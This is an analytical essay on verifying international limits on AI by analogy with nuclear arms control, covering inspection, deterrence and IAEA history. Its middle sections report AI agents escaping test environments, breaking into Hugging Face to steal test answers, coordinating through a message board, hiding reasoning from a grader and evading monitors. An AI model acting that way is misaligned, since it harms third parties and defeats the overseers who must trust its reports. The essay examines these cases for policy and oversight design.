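### Evidence short of a catastrophe

Some of the evidence that changed nuclear policy came from measurements and models. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected about 300,000 baby teeth and tested them for strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions. The amount rose as the superpowers tested more bombs. Nobody could identify a child killed by the fallout, but parents could understand the result and competent laboratories could repeat it. The survey helped turn American opinion against testing in the atmosphere, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet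 Union banned in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis, a near miss in October 1962, had also frightened both superpowers into negotiating.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's security centre, CISAC, compares AI to nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. It suggests that AI will do harm more through uncertain chains of disruption than through one sudden blow. Such harm would be hard to trace to a cause, which makes shared alarm less likely. However, American and Soviet scientists modelled nuclear winter in the 1980s, and Gorbachev later said that their findings had influenced him, even though no nuclear winter had ever happened.

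Scientists on both sides could examine the fallout and the climate models for themselves. Outside scientists cannot check a company's warning about its own secret model in this way, and the company may profit from sounding either alarming or reassuring. With open-weight models, however, American and Chinese institutes could run the same test on the same model, for example to see whether it helps novices with a dangerous procedure or tries to evade its monitors, and compare the results without seeing each other's secrets. Open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so the warning would come late, but perhaps not too late. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so the tests would have to improve.

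Governments could also decide in advance what evidence would require them to act. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaty texts now, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks, so that diplomats would not have to start from nothing in a crisis. Chesterman and Hall go further and want the institution in place first, because they think guardrails are almost always cheaper than repairs. A conditional promise should be easier to obtain than an immediate limit, because a government that thinks the danger is remote expects never to have to keep the promise. The signatories would still need to trust somebody to judge whether a red line had been crossed.

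## What changes if the controlled technology can act on its own?

Some of the red lines that governments might draw concern AI systems that escape their operators' control. No nuclear, chemical or aviation treaty has needed such a line, because those treaties cover technologies that cannot act on their own. Plutonium does not try to leave its container, and it behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. The IAEA designed its seals and cameras to catch people, since only people could evade the rules.

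A nuclear inspector has one possible opponent, the operator, with or without its government's help. An inspector of AI could also be opposed by the AI system itself. An honest operator might make a false declaration because the system had done something that nobody noticed. Nuclear operators make honest mistakes too, but their measurement errors go in both directions and statisticians can estimate their size. If an AI system hid its actions, the resulting errors would all go in one direction.

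### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was the break-in that Hugging Face analysed with GLM-5.2. The models were taking a test of hacking skill, and to find out what they could do, OpenAI had reduced their usual refusals. The models stole the test's answers from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

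The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. Two researchers from METR and a contractor for the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated. They found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had cooperated through a message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May but did not recognise what was happening.

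OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment online, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. Anthropic later counted four such incidents. In August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a separate test, where AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Meta has also said that one of its models hacked real systems during testing.

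Both leading companies then slowed down, though neither stopped developing new models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. It had resumed most of this work by the end of August.

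The incidents are good evidence that agents will cross their operators' boundaries to finish a narrow task. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems want to escape human control. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research described the OpenAI agents as seeking a high score and did not find a longer-term scheme. Anthropic attributes its own models' behaviour to recklessness and motivated reasoning, because the models may have explained away signs that the internet was real.

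An earlier case came closer to deliberate concealment. In one training episode, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model reasoned about disguising its actions from the program that graded it, but left this reasoning out of its written notes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes the episode and adds that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model. A record that a model falsified to win a test score is still false, so the motive might not matter much to an inspector.

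To study the causes, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated companies and repeatedly tried to evade monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is one company's study of simulated events, but it suggests inspectors could learn something about a model's likely behaviour from how its developer trained it.

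### Germs, worms and false alarms

Regulators have some experience with things that spread or act without a person's help. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the same building. Nobody had stolen a sample, so counting the laboratory's samples would not have revealed the escape. Biosafety rules therefore cover how a laboratory contains its germs as well as which germs it holds. Germs can also defeat a control in a crude way, by evolving resistance to drugs, but they cannot read a laboratory's procedures or alter its records.

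Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, are closer to AI in form. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released one that spread far faster than he intended and disrupted thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of those on the internet. The worm could do only what Morris had programmed it to do, whereas the OpenAI agents worked out for themselves where the answers might be.

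Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, is the best precedent for software that misleads the people monitoring a nuclear site. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz while showing the plant's operators normal readings. IAEA cameras still recorded workers removing roughly a tenth of the machines, although the inspectors did not know why. The cameras were useful because the worm could not reach them. AI inspectors would want similar evidence from outside the system they were inspecting, such as power meters and network records on separate equipment.

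An error in an early-warning system could start a war that nobody wanted. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. The usual lesson is to keep a person between the machine and the decision. This safeguard works only if the person has enough time and some independent reason to doubt the machine, and it would be hard to apply to each of 1,200 agents working at once.

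### What inspectors would check, and when

During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have given an agency an accurate list of every chip and every copy of its models, and the list would have shown nothing wrong. Inspectors would also have needed to know what each copy could access, whether the copies could communicate, and what was monitoring them.

Some safeguards on AI agents, such as monitoring, use computing power that an agency could measure. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, although the figure varies widely. At that rate, a developer using 100,000 chips to run agents would need about 20,000 more to monitor them. An agency that kept accounts of chip time could ask the developer to show where those 20,000 were.

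Monthly inspections, which suit plutonium, would be far too slow for an agent that can do damage in hours. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding a problem, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real threat within another 30 minutes. Inspectors could not match that speed, so they would mostly have to test whether the developer's alarms worked, for example by setting one off without warning.

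The timing of inspections would have to change too. The most capable model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An agency that tested models only before release, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft, would never have examined it. Bessent says the American and Chinese talks will cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), but that may also be too late. The developers' own accounts and the Institute for Security and Technology's description of the 24-hour review suggest several earlier points at which to look:

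| Stage | What happened in 2026 | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them | Records of faulty tasks and of warnings that staff dismissed |
| Tests inside the company | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Isolation of test computers, coverage of monitors, response to alarms |
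| Tests by outside firms | Claude models reached real systems from a partner's test environment | The same conditions on the partner's computers |
| Wider use by staff | Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before staff could use a new model widely as an agent | The results of the review |
| Release | Both companies offered some models to selected partners first | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards |

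Testing was a weak point at both companies. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Anthropic says that its security effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. An agency that tested dangerous abilities would be such a third party, so it could cause an incident itself, as AISI's test did. A nuclear inspector who takes swab samples does not run this risk. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the test environment is properly isolated before every evaluation, and an agency would need to make the same check.

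Inspectors might also have to verify a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic announced theirs voluntarily, and Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together. IAEA inspectors did something comparable from 1994 to 2002, when they confirmed that North Korea was keeping its reactor at Yongbyon shut down. A shut-down reactor gives off much less heat, but chips that stop training can go on answering customers' questions, so a site's power use might hardly change. Inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing.

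### Checking the inspectors' own AI tools

An agency would probably need AI to read those records. When Anthropic searched its past tests for similar incidents, it used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had picked out. A person spending one minute on each would need about 80 years of full-time work.

The reviewer in this case was a Claude model checking the records of other Claude models, so it might share their blind spots or interpret an ambiguous action as charitably as they had. An inspectorate could reduce this risk by using tools from several developers and hiding known violations among the records to see whether the tools find them. Anthropic's search passed a small test of this kind by finding the four incidents the company already knew about, but four cases are too few to show how often the tool would miss one. Human checks also need testing, since Anthropic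 found that its staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training tasks.

The records may also be unreliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check this text for signs of trouble. Anthropic tries not to train on it because that could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning, but found this spring that some training runs had used it by accident. Inspectors who relied on a model's written reasoning would therefore need its training history to judge how much to trust it.

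### Does fear of losing control bring rivals together?

Some people think autonomy makes an agreement easier. Since a system that escapes control could harm its own country first, each government benefits if the other is careful, even if neither trusts the other. Concern about catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for September's summit between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments agreed on an incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face attack.

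Nuclear weapons also led to some cooperation of this kind. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. That was 26 years after Hiroshima, so diplomacy on AI accidents has started much sooner. But the agreement did not limit either side's arsenal, and an AI channel could similarly have no effect on the race.

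The channel is also still vague. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The American and Chinese governments do not seem to fear the same thing. In September Amodei called for cooperation with China on slowing AI, but also for keeping the American restrictions on chip sales. In response, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering" and a state newspaper called his proposals a "Cold War playbook", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports. Trump argues that regulation would help China win the race. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thinks the leaders need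 only acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. That acknowledgement would be enough for the two countries to exchange warnings, but not for them to let inspectors into each other's laboratories.

### Autonomy as a safety problem

The opposite argument is that a badly behaved agent is a defective product, which existing rules can handle. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to this view when they say companies should be liable for what their agents do. In aviation, for example, both Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved an automatic system that relied on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts. Regulators grounded the aircraft, Boeing redesigned the system, and US airlines could fly the plane again after 20 months, all without the need for a new treaty.

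Much of the response to the 2026 incidents has also been ordinary engineering, such as isolating computers, limiting access and improving alarms. But product rules normally apply to things a company sells, and OpenAI's prototype was never for sale. The rules for nuclear plants are a closer model, because a plant must operate safely whether or not it has customers.

International law already covers part of the problem. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) explains that a state is responsible for AI systems its agencies use, even if a system goes beyond its instructions. The state is not directly responsible for a private company's system, but it must take reasonable care to prevent harm to other countries and notify them if harm occurs. Chesterman proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA to enforce a few red lines, including a ban on uncontainable AI. Another possible red line would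 require any AI system's conduct to be traceable to somebody with a presence in at least one state. Hugging Face had disclosed its break-in the week before OpenAI announced whose models were responsible.

Some of the lawmakers who wrote the existing rules doubt that the rules are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), legislators from New York, Illinois and California, call the incidents a warning shot and expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. They want developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work that third parties can verify.

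The comparison with aircraft is weakest in testing. The 737 MAX's software responded the same way to the same faulty reading, so engineers could reproduce the fault and correct it. AI models are less predictable. They recognise some tests and increasingly exploit loopholes in them, as Bengio and colleagues report. Ordinary safety rules would probably have prevented most of the 2026 incidents if regulators had applied them inside laboratories, but they would be much less reliable against a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test.

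## Do winner-take-all stakes rule out a stable agreement?

A government might enforce safety rules at its laboratories but refuse to limit how fast they advance. It would have good reason to refuse if it thought that the first country to build the most advanced AI would dominate all the others, because it could never recover if a rival cheated successfully. Strategists call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Sceptics argue that nuclear arms control never had to deal with one, because by the time the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits, neither could have won a nuclear war.

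### Why mutual assured destruction allowed limits

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack on its own forces. Missile submarines were the main guarantee of this, because an attacker could not expect to find them all. This condition, known as mutual assured destruction (MAD), removed the main reason to strike first.

It also made extra weapons nearly worthless. In the 1960s, analysts working for US defence secretary Robert McNamara estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about 76% of Soviet industry and 800 would destroy 77%. A country that secretly built a few hundred more missiles than a treaty allowed would have gained very little, so each side could accept a limit without certain proof that the other was keeping it. The American negotiator Paul Nitze later defined effective verification as detecting any militarily significant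 violation in time to respond.

MAD required both sides to stay vulnerable. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might think it could strike first and survive retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the superpowers signed alongside the 1972 limit on launchers, therefore allowed each only two defensive sites, with 100 interceptors at each site.

### The claim that a lead in AI would be decisive

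Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who also proposed treating chips like enriched uranium, expect no such balance between a country with superintelligence and one without. The argument, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, develop further, runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer's AI systems learn to do AI research without human help, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion".
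2. The developer runs a huge number of these systems at once, and each generation designs a better one, so a lead of a few months grows much larger.
3. The developer's government uses the resulting systems to invent weapons faster than any rival can copy them.
4. Some of these weapons, such as far better missile defences or cyberweapons, stop nuclear retaliation from working.

METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before is some evidence that this process has started, although people still direct the work. The last step is the most doubtful. A single American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each, so a country that wanted to escape retaliation would have to find almost all of its rival's submarines or stop almost all of their missiles. To stop the missiles, it would have to build thousands of better interceptors as well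 as invent them, probably in view of the rival's satellites. A cyberattack on the rival's command systems would need no factories, but nobody could be sure beforehand that it would work. Nuclear weapons may therefore limit the value of an AI lead, at least between countries that have them.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to substitute what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for the missing balance. If one state bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage its AI projects. They might begin by covertly spoiling training runs and go as far as physically attacking data centres. Because every state would expect this response, none would make the bid. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is realistic because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because most laboratories have lax security.

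Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr wrote RAND's reply, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and Mazarr repeats its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to choose when to strike, since no obvious threshold separates ordinary research from a bid for dominance. Each would therefore watch the other with near paranoia, which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

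History partly supports the doubts about credibility. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first bomb test in October 1964 but held back, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons either, whereas the United States and China both do.

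Other critics dispute the logic of the threat. *The jackpot jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Mazarr explains that this could happen if each side responded to the threat by racing harder, since a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then block the attack.

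Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They also argue that a threat doesn't need a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks. If he is right, there would be too little time for sabotage or inspections.

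The two camps draw opposite lessons from the Cold War about whether to protect data centres. MAD worked because cities stayed exposed while missiles were safe at sea. Hendrycks and Khoja liken data centres to cities, and advise against hardening them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr would disperse and defend data centres, as navies did with missiles, so that nobody could gain by attacking them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience.

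This disagreement matters to an inspectorate because its list of declared sites would also be a list of targets for sabotage. A country that expected sabotage would have a reason to hide some of its data centres even if it did not intend to cheat. But Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would push governments towards verification, since rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect violations and stop them.

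### How likely would detection have to be?

A simple model shows how the size of the prize affects an agreement. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two countries promise to stay below some limit on AI development. A country that keeps its promise receives a payoff S. If it cheats and nobody notices, it receives V. If the other side detects the cheating in time to respond, it receives P. With a chance of detection d, cheating is worth on average:

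d × P + (1 − d) × V

Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating if this is no larger than S, which means:

d ≥ (V − S) / (V − P)

Suppose complying with an agreement is worth 40 to a party and being caught cheating is worth 0. If undetected cheating is worth 100, the chance of detection must be at least 60% to deter it. If it is worth 1,000, the chance must be at least 96%. Under mutual assured destruction, cheating brought little more than compliance did. If undetected cheating were worth 45, for example, a detection chance of about 11% would be enough.

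Several inspections can add up to a high chance of detection. A hundred-day training run would span about three monthly inspections. If the inspections were independent, a 26% chance of catching the run on each visit would give a 60% chance overall, and a 66% chance on each visit would give 96%. But the visits would not be independent if the run took place at a site the inspectors didn't know about, because they would miss it every time.

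Harsher punishment can make up for weaker detection. If P falls to −1,000, restraint holds in the high-stakes case with a 48% chance of detection. But Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a country that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In the model, this makes S equal to P, so no chance of detection below 100% is enough. A threat of sabotage alone would therefore be a weak basis for an agreement. Countries that kept to the limit would need to gain something from it, such as a share of the benefits of AI or confidence that their rivals had also slowed down.

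The risk of losing control of an AI system makes cheating less attractive. Suppose that a cheat who escapes detection might still lose control of the system, with a payoff of −1,000. The value of V is then the average of the prize and this disaster, weighted by their chances:

| Chance of losing control | Detection needed if the prize is 100 | Detection needed if the prize is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
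| 0% | 60% | 96% |
| 5% | 11% | 96% |
| 10% | None | 95% |
| 40% | None | 80% |
| 50% | None | None |

A small risk is enough to deter a country that expects a modest prize, but it has little effect on one that expects to dominate the world. The severity of the disaster also matters. If a disaster has a payoff of −10,000, a 10% risk removes the temptation to cheat even when the prize is 1,000. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at 10%. A leader who believed this, and who thought a secret project would add to the danger, would have little reason to cheat, but one who trusted the country's own engineers to prevent a disaster would still be tempted.

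Countries act on what they believe these payoffs are. A country that does not want to cheat may still leave an agreement because it thinks its rival sees a larger prize in cheating. Inspections therefore also have to reassure the country that is keeping its promise.

### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The nearest historical case of a decisive lead is the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. That lead did not bring dominance. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only 9 bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, while Soviet troops greatly outnumbered Western forces in Europe.

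Some people wanted to exploit the American nuclear monopoly before it ended. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive strike on the Soviet Union. President Truman did not attempt one, and American intelligence would have been a poor guide to when to strike. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one the following month.

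The American atomic monopoly is a weak guide to AI in one important way, because owning the bomb did not help American scientists invent the next weapon, whereas the main fear about AI is that a lead would speed up its owner's research. The monopoly still shows that a government can hold an enormous military advantage and struggle to use it to control other countries.

It also suggests that rivals agree more easily when they are roughly equal. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when it had no bomb, and the two sides accepted limits on long-range missiles only after the Soviet arsenal had caught up. The United States and China are probably months apart in AI, as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in their criticism of MAIM. By this reasoning, now is a better time to negotiate than a future in which one country is far ahead.

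### If the gains are gradual and shared

Mazarr doubts that the decisive moment will ever come. He expects superintelligence to emerge in small steps and at different speeds in different fields. A discovery in biology still needs testing, and a new product needs a factory, so an advantage in AI would take years to become an advantage in power. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) similarly compares the competition to a marathon in which countries gain by spreading AI through their economies. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) defines the winner as the country with the largest gains after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

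If this view is right, undetected cheating is worth only a little more than compliance, and imperfect inspection would be good enough. The short lag between closed and open-weight models supports this view, because a leader whose methods and abilities leak within months cannot keep much of a monopoly. But the same lag means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. A developer six months behind has about a third of the leader's time horizon if horizons double every 3.6 months, and about a tenth if they double every 1.8 months.

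Mazarr concedes that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. He sees little sign that either government expects a sudden defeat, and recommends that each promise not to attack the other's AI projects while strengthening its own defences and intelligence gathering. Such promises would be easier to make than an agreement that requires inspections, but they would not limit what anyone built.

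### What companies and governments did in 2026

Leading AI companies have faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Axios called it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing even though all would prefer to slow down together. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a joint pause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that a meaningful pause would need several laboratories in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

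The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* sought government help for the same reason, "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

In September companies began to make commitments of their own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts, such as METR's staff, would have continuing access to a company much as employees do, and would check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
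- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as verification allowed.

Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Amodei sought an exemption from US antitrust law so that companies could coordinate, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). That month OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

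Anthropic went further on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, and that Amodei said this was not a response to any incident. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

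These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the winner-take-all argument. Companies that saw first place as worth any risk would not have delayed their best models without an agreement. But the companies gave up little, since horizons grow by only about 9% in 14 days at METR's latest doubling time. Embedded evaluators may matter more because they would make a broken promise easier to detect, but so far they concern American companies. Amodei also wants pacing to preserve the American lead, and Beijing is unlikely to accept that as the purpose of a joint limit.

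The two governments did much less. Their September summit produced the incident channel and the dialogue but no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult. By the end of the November talks, neither had accepted a limit on its own AI development. The incident channel does little to detect cheating because each government chooses whether to report what has gone wrong.

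## Did nuclear control once face the same obstacles?

Governments worried about rivals cheating long before AI. In 1946 American experts concluded that inspection alone could not control atomic energy, and the IAEA later spent years with almost nothing to inspect. Diplomats eventually found ways around several obstacles that critics now treat as unique to AI, but progress was slow and some of the solutions caused new problems.

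### Inspection looked hopeless in 1946

In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how to control atomic energy. The committee passed the question to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power authority. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and three company executives. They toured the bomb plants and worked on the problem for about seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out their conclusions.

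The consultants first looked for a workable inspection system and gave up. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that the facts "preclude any reasonable reliance upon inspection as the primary safeguard" while atomic energy stayed in national hands. A country's peaceful reactor could also make plutonium for bombs, and if only good faith and inspectors stood in the way, each country would be tempted to evade the rules. Military planners agreed about inspection. A paper for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the State Department later published, found no realistic system yet that would stop a country from making bombs, and recommended keeping industrial know-how as secret as the bomb.

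To remove the rivalry, the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving safe activities to countries and companies. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage by seizing those on its territory. The plan relied on "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such fuel was not technically possible, although people then believed it was.

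Bernard Baruch changed the plan before presenting it to the UN that June. His version let private companies keep mining and refining uranium, threatened violators with swift punishment and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. It would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with all bombs destroyed within three months. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

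Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to defeat the plan. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

The closest AI equivalent to the authority Baruch proposed is the "CERN for AI" that Hassabis favours, and it would face the same argument over who must disclose or give something up first. The country leading in AI would want to see its rivals' chip inventories before it slowed down, and the rivals would want it to slow down first.

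Nuclear inspection became workable only after governments greatly narrowed its task. Under the NPT, inspectors check only states that have given up the bomb. The experts of 1946 faced a harder problem, because the two rivals both wanted the weapon. The United States and China are closer to that position in AI, so the later success of nuclear safeguards is only partly reassuring.

### An agency with little to inspect

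In *Looking back*, David Fischer, a South African diplomat who helped draft the IAEA's statute, recalls four main tasks in Eisenhower's proposal for the agency. Its chief purpose, he writes, was to take so much nuclear material out of American and Soviet stocks that neither side could deliver a surprise knock-out blow. When the agency opened in 1957, there was no prospect of carrying out any of the four tasks soon.

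The first safeguards agreement, in January 1959, covered one small Japanese reactor and its fuel. According to *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007), the Soviet Union called safeguards a "spider's web" for trapping developing countries, India distrusted them, and some western European governments resisted them to protect their own regional system, Euratom. The first general rules, in 1961, were weak. Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit, and the host government chose the port or airport where they arrived and the routes they travelled.

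The United States also bypassed the agency. It had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959 and at first checked compliance with many of them itself. One reason, according to the official history quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?*, was that the IAEA had no effective safeguards. Another was that direct deals let the United States choose its partners.

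Two political decisions rescued the IAEA. In 1963 the Soviet Union started to support safeguards, which Fischer attributes partly to better relations after the Cuban missile crisis but mainly to worry about West Germany's nuclear industry. In the mid-1960s the United States began handing its inspections over to the agency. By 1968, eleven years after the agency opened, its rules covered almost every kind of nuclear plant.

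An AI agency would have plenty to inspect from its first day, since the large data centres already exist, but like the early IAEA, it would lack the authority to enter them. As in the American nuclear agreements, a country that sells AI chips could require buyers to accept inspections, then transfer the inspections to an international body once other governments trusted it. Like those agreements, this would cover the buyers but not the seller.

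### West Germany and Japan feared spies

The NPT took effect in 1970 and required every member without nuclear weapons to place all its nuclear material under safeguards. It would have achieved little without West Germany and Japan, which had the industry to build bombs. Both worried that inspectors would steal their trade secrets, and they resented a treaty that required no inspections of their American, British and French competitors.

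The compromise of 1971 kept human inspections to a minimum. Normally, inspectors could go only to "strategic points" that the agency and the government had agreed on in advance, and only in plants that the government had declared. At a fuel factory, for example, they might measure the uranium entering and leaving without seeing the machines in between. The United States and Britain also volunteered to open some of their civilian plants to inspection, so that their companies would not have an unfair advantage.

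The arrangement satisfied the doubters, though the main western European states and Japan ratified the treaty only in 1975 and 1976. It also protected confidential information well. Baker's 2023 study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, quotes a 1998 IAEA history that reports no known substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970.

AI companies have even stronger reasons for this fear. Strategic points would help only if inspectors could learn what they needed from a place such as a chip's activity log, without reading the code or the weights. Engineers have proposed such logs, but no treaty has yet relied on one.

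### Three inspections a year or seven

The test-ban talks stalled over detection. Seismographs could pick up underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that neither came from a technical expert.

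An invented example shows why the science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose that seismographs recorded 70 ambiguous events a year and that inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 4% chance of finding a single hidden test, and seven would have a 10% chance. If the cheating country carried out five tests, the chances would rise to 20% and 42%. Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but a determined sceptic could have called either number inadequate, and a government that valued the treaty could have accepted either.

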